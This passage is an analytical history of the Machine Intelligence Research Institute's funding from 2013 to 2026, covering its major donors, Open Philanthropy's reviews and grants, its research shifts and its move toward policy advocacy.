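| 2013 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

If the foundation gave nothing in 2015, donations from everyone else grew by about 60% that year. In the summer alone, 263 donors gave $631,957, two and a half times the foundation's last known grant. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, called the summer campaign MIRI's biggest fundraiser to date.

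Contributions dipped between 2013 and 2014, while Thiel was still giving. The dip probably has more to do with Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple currency system. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), a single gift of Ripple from McCaleb made up a third of the 2013 total, or roughly $440,000. That is well above any gift from Thiel with a known date, so MIRI had a larger donor before Thiel stopped giving.

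Thiel's foundation may have tapered off its giving with a few smaller grants after 2014, but the loss was negligible compared with the growth in other people's donations.

### The new donors

From 2015 to 2024 MIRI received $56.6 million in contributions, about 35 times the total it credits to Thiel's foundation. Much of this came from people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency. Other large shares came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances. The totals below come from MIRI, which updated them in April 2026, and leave out two large gifts that arrived that year.

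| Donor | Total |
|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor (2018 and 2021) | Unpublished, probably more than $15.9 million |
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.63 million |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.63 million |

The first row is partly a guess, based on a separate list of MIRI's largest contributors that has the anonymous investor at the top and seems to be in roughly descending order. Tallinn's own gifts exceed those of Thiel's foundation by only $4,447. If one also counts money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his support may be up to three times as large.

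Cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017, and gifts of cryptocurrency made up about 42% of what MIRI raised that year. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced $1.01 million from an Ethereum investor, then its largest donation. Buterin gave $764,970 and a group of professional poker players gave about $296,000. MIRI's fundraiser that year raised twice its highest target.

Later donations were no less concentrated than the early ones. In 2007 Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell gave at least 51% of the institute's donations. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the Ethereum investor and Buterin gave 52%, although MIRI had 745 donors by then.

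In 2021 MIRI's funding became extremely concentrated among a few donors. When a charity calculates its share of public support for the tax authorities, it may leave out "unusual grants", large, unexpected gifts that would distort the result. In the schedule attached to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, MIRI counted only $5.3 million of the $25.8 million it received in 2021. The remaining $20.5 million presumably came from a handful of people, very likely including the anonymous Ethereum investor. Together with the grants that Open Philanthropy announced between 2016 and 2020, those gifts would account for over 60% of MIRI's contributions from 2015 to 2024.

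MIRI therefore still depended on a few donors, though they changed from year to year. Its funding was now more vulnerable to a fall in cryptocurrency prices than to one investor losing interest. After one very good year, it had enough money not to worry about funding for a while.

### Open Philanthropy's doubts

Most of these donors gave no public reasons, but Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) published pages of them, many unflattering. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was in a position to offer or withhold a grant to the institute, four years after he had advised donors not to give it money.

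Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five results from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. The technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei reviewed the written papers, with two advisers on each. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky about his strategy in 2013. Christiano had worked with him on mathematics, which was one reason older papers were left out. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

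The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that can reason about its own proofs. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

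MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence. For example, if reviewers dismiss 90% of bad work of this kind and 80% of good work, someone who thought the research had a 50% chance of being good should lower that estimate only to 47% after a bad review. MIRI may have been right, but if qualified outsiders can't recognise good work, a donor has to take the researchers' word for it.

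Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It thought one could argue for any sum between that and nothing, and settled on $500,000, about 22% of MIRI's contributions in 2016. It gave something partly because its own judgement might be wrong, since so few people worked on the problem or were qualified to assess it. It also credited MIRI with describing the difficulty of giving AI good goals as early as 2001. Part of the grant was meant as payment for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant the following year. After two years it would want a stronger case for the theory, impressive results from MIRI's new work on machine learning, or some other clear benefit.

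Soares disagreed with the verdict on the theory. According to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, MIRI was more pessimistic than many at Open Philanthropy about making advanced AI safe without methods more principled than those of machine learning. On that view, research close to current practice might be easier to judge but miss the main problem.

### Dewey's critique

Dewey, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his own view in 2017. He thought the best argument for MIRI's theory was an appeal to basic science. On this argument, people may be unable to correct a very powerful AI once it is running. If its designers can't say how such a system ought to reason, they will probably make mistakes, and even small ones could be disastrous, so they should work out the principles first. Dewey did not dismiss the idea, because physicists and mathematicians have often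 made important discoveries by refusing to accept a confused explanation.

His main objection was that he could find no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system. The closest precedent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, had at most inspired people. He also thought that if the work were good basic science, it would have won over more AI researchers by then. Given these two doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI.

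He cut that to about 10% because he saw a more promising approach. An AI could learn to reason from human demonstrations and from human approval of its reasoning, and could ask for help whenever it was unsure or in an unfamiliar situation. It would not need a perfect understanding of what people want, because even a rough one would be enough to predict that they would disapprove of being killed.

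Soares replied that small decisions made early can cause trouble that is very hard to remove. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice has caused security holes in programs ever since. But he also said that a flawed design for an AI would most likely fail to work, or misbehave so obviously that nobody would want to use it.

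Dewey was right about the direction of the field. Today's leading systems learn from text people wrote and from people's ratings of their answers, and their designers didn't need MIRI's theory to build them. His approach has not yet proved safe for systems much more capable than people, the case MIRI cared about.

Even with a 10% chance, he wanted the work to continue because hardly anyone else would fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to test whether its theory had a future, and was ambivalent about helping it grow.

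### The grants grow

Open Philanthropy helped MIRI grow anyway, with a grant in October 2017 of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of its budget. It gave two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. On balance it was still sceptical of the research, but more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

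Open Philanthropy made two more large grants. Sources give different amounts for the first, made in February 2019, because Open Philanthropy added money that November. Open Philanthropy gives the final figure as $2,652,500 over two years. It left the amount to a committee that pooled its members' judgements of organisations linked to effective altruism. In 2020 it granted a further $7,703,750. Including $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety, all its announced grants to MIRI come to about $14.8 million. MIRI gives a total over $1 million higher, perhaps because it counts matching money.

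The main grants were all for general support, so MIRI could spend them as it chose. Scepticism reduced the size of the first one, and with the larger sum MIRI might have hired several more theorists in 2016. We need to look at what happened to the agenda that Open Philanthropy hoped would succeed to tell whether scepticism also changed what the theorists worked on.

### The machine-learning agenda

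MIRI had announced its second research agenda, on machine learning, in May 2016, a few months before the first grant. Jessica Taylor was leading the work by August, according to MIRI (2016).

MIRI's earlier plans and a recent hire explain the new agenda more simply than a wish to please a funder does. The timing invites suspicion, because Open Philanthropy was examining MIRI around then and thought safety research worked best alongside the latest machine learning. But Soares had been considering alternatives to agent foundations in 2015, and MIRI had told donors that it would try other approaches if it had the money. It had also recently hired Taylor, whom Open Philanthropy described as the only person there with much hands-on experience of machine learning.

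The agenda was in decline within about a year. Taylor and her colleague Patrick LaVictoire left in 2017. MIRI hired Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, and Marcello Herreshoff joined full-time. MIRI said that its priorities had shifted to reflect these staff changes, and that the machine-learning problems had proved less obviously tractable than its other work. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, an outside assessment, concluded from MIRI's publications that the turn to machine learning had changed less than the announcement suggested.

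The agenda depended on one or two people and declined when they left. A lack of money can't explain the decline, since 2017 was MIRI's best year for fundraising up to then. MIRI spent less than it had planned, mainly because the researchers on this agenda had moved on.

It is hard to see a funder's influence in any of this. Open Philanthropy had said that good results in machine learning were one way for MIRI to earn further support. MIRI let that work shrink, and a few months later Open Philanthropy gave it a grant seven and a half times as large as the last, chiefly because of a theorem-heavy paper from the old agenda.

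### Writing code in private

MIRI had meanwhile started new research, which Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update*. It involved building software to test the staff's intuitions about how an AI might reason. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by making small adjustments to its numbers to reduce its errors. Gradient descent works on many kinds of tasks but produces systems that people struggle to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand from the start. It did not expect to match the speed of ordinary machine learning.

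Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old, or the best mathematician of 1700, might ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. A modern student can avoid this confusion because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

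He gave several reasons for the change of direction. The ideas had come from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself, and Fallenstein had begun an early version around 2015, before the cryptocurrency boom and Open Philanthropy's first grant. The staff had also become more worried. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that MIRI's senior people had decided AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI also had enough money to add new approaches to the old ones.

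Money mattered more in this change than in any earlier one. Spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020, and much of the increase went to salaries. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic, earned about $400,000 from MIRI in 2020, while Yudkowsky earned about $150,000. Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work.

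The institute began some experiments once it was richer, as one would expect if a small budget had held it back before. It wrote programs to explore its own theories, and took little interest in the systems that Google and OpenAI were building. Soares thought that an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to make safe, however much researchers improved the reliability of existing systems. MIRI's questions remained much the same, and he warned readers that anyone bored by logical induction would probably be bored by the new research too.

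Outsiders could not judge the results. MIRI had published less and less of its new research since early 2017, for fear of speeding up AI development, and by late 2018 it kept new results private by default, though some work on agent foundations still appeared. About 70% of the money that Open Philanthropy granted MIRI between 2016 and 2020 came in 2019 and 2020, when most of the new research was secret. Open Philanthropy may have learned more in private conversations, but despite its scepticism it was evidently willing to fund work that its advisers could not review as they had in 2016.

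Around the end of 2020, MIRI acknowledged that the new research had fallen short of its hopes. One employee later described a large research push in 2020 and 2021 as a good bet that had produced essentially nothing. Few organisations admit disappointing results so plainly, but because the research is secret, outsiders still can't check whether the bet was a good one.

The work ended because the staff no longer believed they had a research programme worth expanding, not because MIRI lacked money. MIRI received $25.8 million in 2021 and finished the year with enough to cover more than four years' spending. It then scaled back, spending $5.3 million in 2022, less than in any of the previous three years.

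### From research to warning

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI paused its public communications in 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. Malo Bourgon, its long-serving chief operating officer, became chief executive in 2023, and Soares moved from executive director to president. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

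Much of what MIRI still called research had also changed. In its tax return for 2024, MIRI described the research team's work as serving "AI governance goals" and listed a paper on how countries could verify an international agreement about AI. The new technical governance team studied, for example, whether inspectors could monitor the computing power AI companies use. MIRI kept only a small amount of research on making AI itself safe.

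Donors can hardly have pushed MIRI into this. From 2022 to 2024 it received $3.4 million in contributions and spent $18.7 million, largely from savings. Its 2024 contributions totaled $595,907, slightly less than the $599,970 it paid Yudkowsky, one of its 28 employees. MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, so these low figures don't mean that donors had turned against it. But it was spending money that people had given for a quite different purpose or for no stated purpose.

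In *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), MIRI said it was unsure how many funders of its earlier research would support work on policy and communications, though it thought the new strategy might be easier to fund. An organisation that chose its work to suit donors would have tried to find this out first. MIRI changed course because its leaders had concluded that nobody would learn to make superintelligent AI safe in time, and that governments had to stop companies from building it. The windfall of 2021 let them act on that belief for three years without fundraising.

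Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Interviews with them drew millions of views, and several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI (2025) said that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Alongside the book, MIRI published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Its governance team then developed the draft into a fuller international agreement.

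### The fundraiser of 2025

By the end of 2025, MIRI's savings were shrinking. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left. It thought it would need about $8 million in 2026, and it preferred to keep two years of spending in reserve, or about $16 million. In December it asked for the $6 million difference.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million in donations, and MIRI would get the matching money only if other donors gave as much. These terms were clearer than those of the institute's 2010 and 2011 campaigns, when it did not say what would happen to unclaimed matching funds. Donors responded slowly, giving $514,853 by Christmas Eve. They gave another $1,287,584 from Christmas Day through December 31, including $582,427 on the last day.

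MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $1.8 million from donors and $3.4 million with the match, or 57% of the target. MIRI pointed out that cryptocurrency prices had been falling, which may have discouraged some of its usual supporters. About 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money, so a good number of MIRI's old supporters were willing to follow it from research into campaigning.

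The book had less effect on the number of donors than one might expect. In the winter of 2018, when MIRI was asking people to support research it would mostly keep secret, it raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018). Seven years later, when it had a bestseller and an audience of millions, almost exactly the same number of people donated, though they gave nearly twice as much on average.

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its target, but in January an anonymous donor offered the remaining $2.9 million. The donor was probably the Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists among its largest contributors for that year. Soon afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The two gifts totaled nearly four times what the fundraiser had raised. Together with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

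Moskovitz's gift was larger than any single grant Open Philanthropy had announced for MIRI's research. Ten years earlier, Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $3 million over two years, largely from the same fortune, to hire more mathematicians, but decided that MIRI's mathematical work did not justify the grant.
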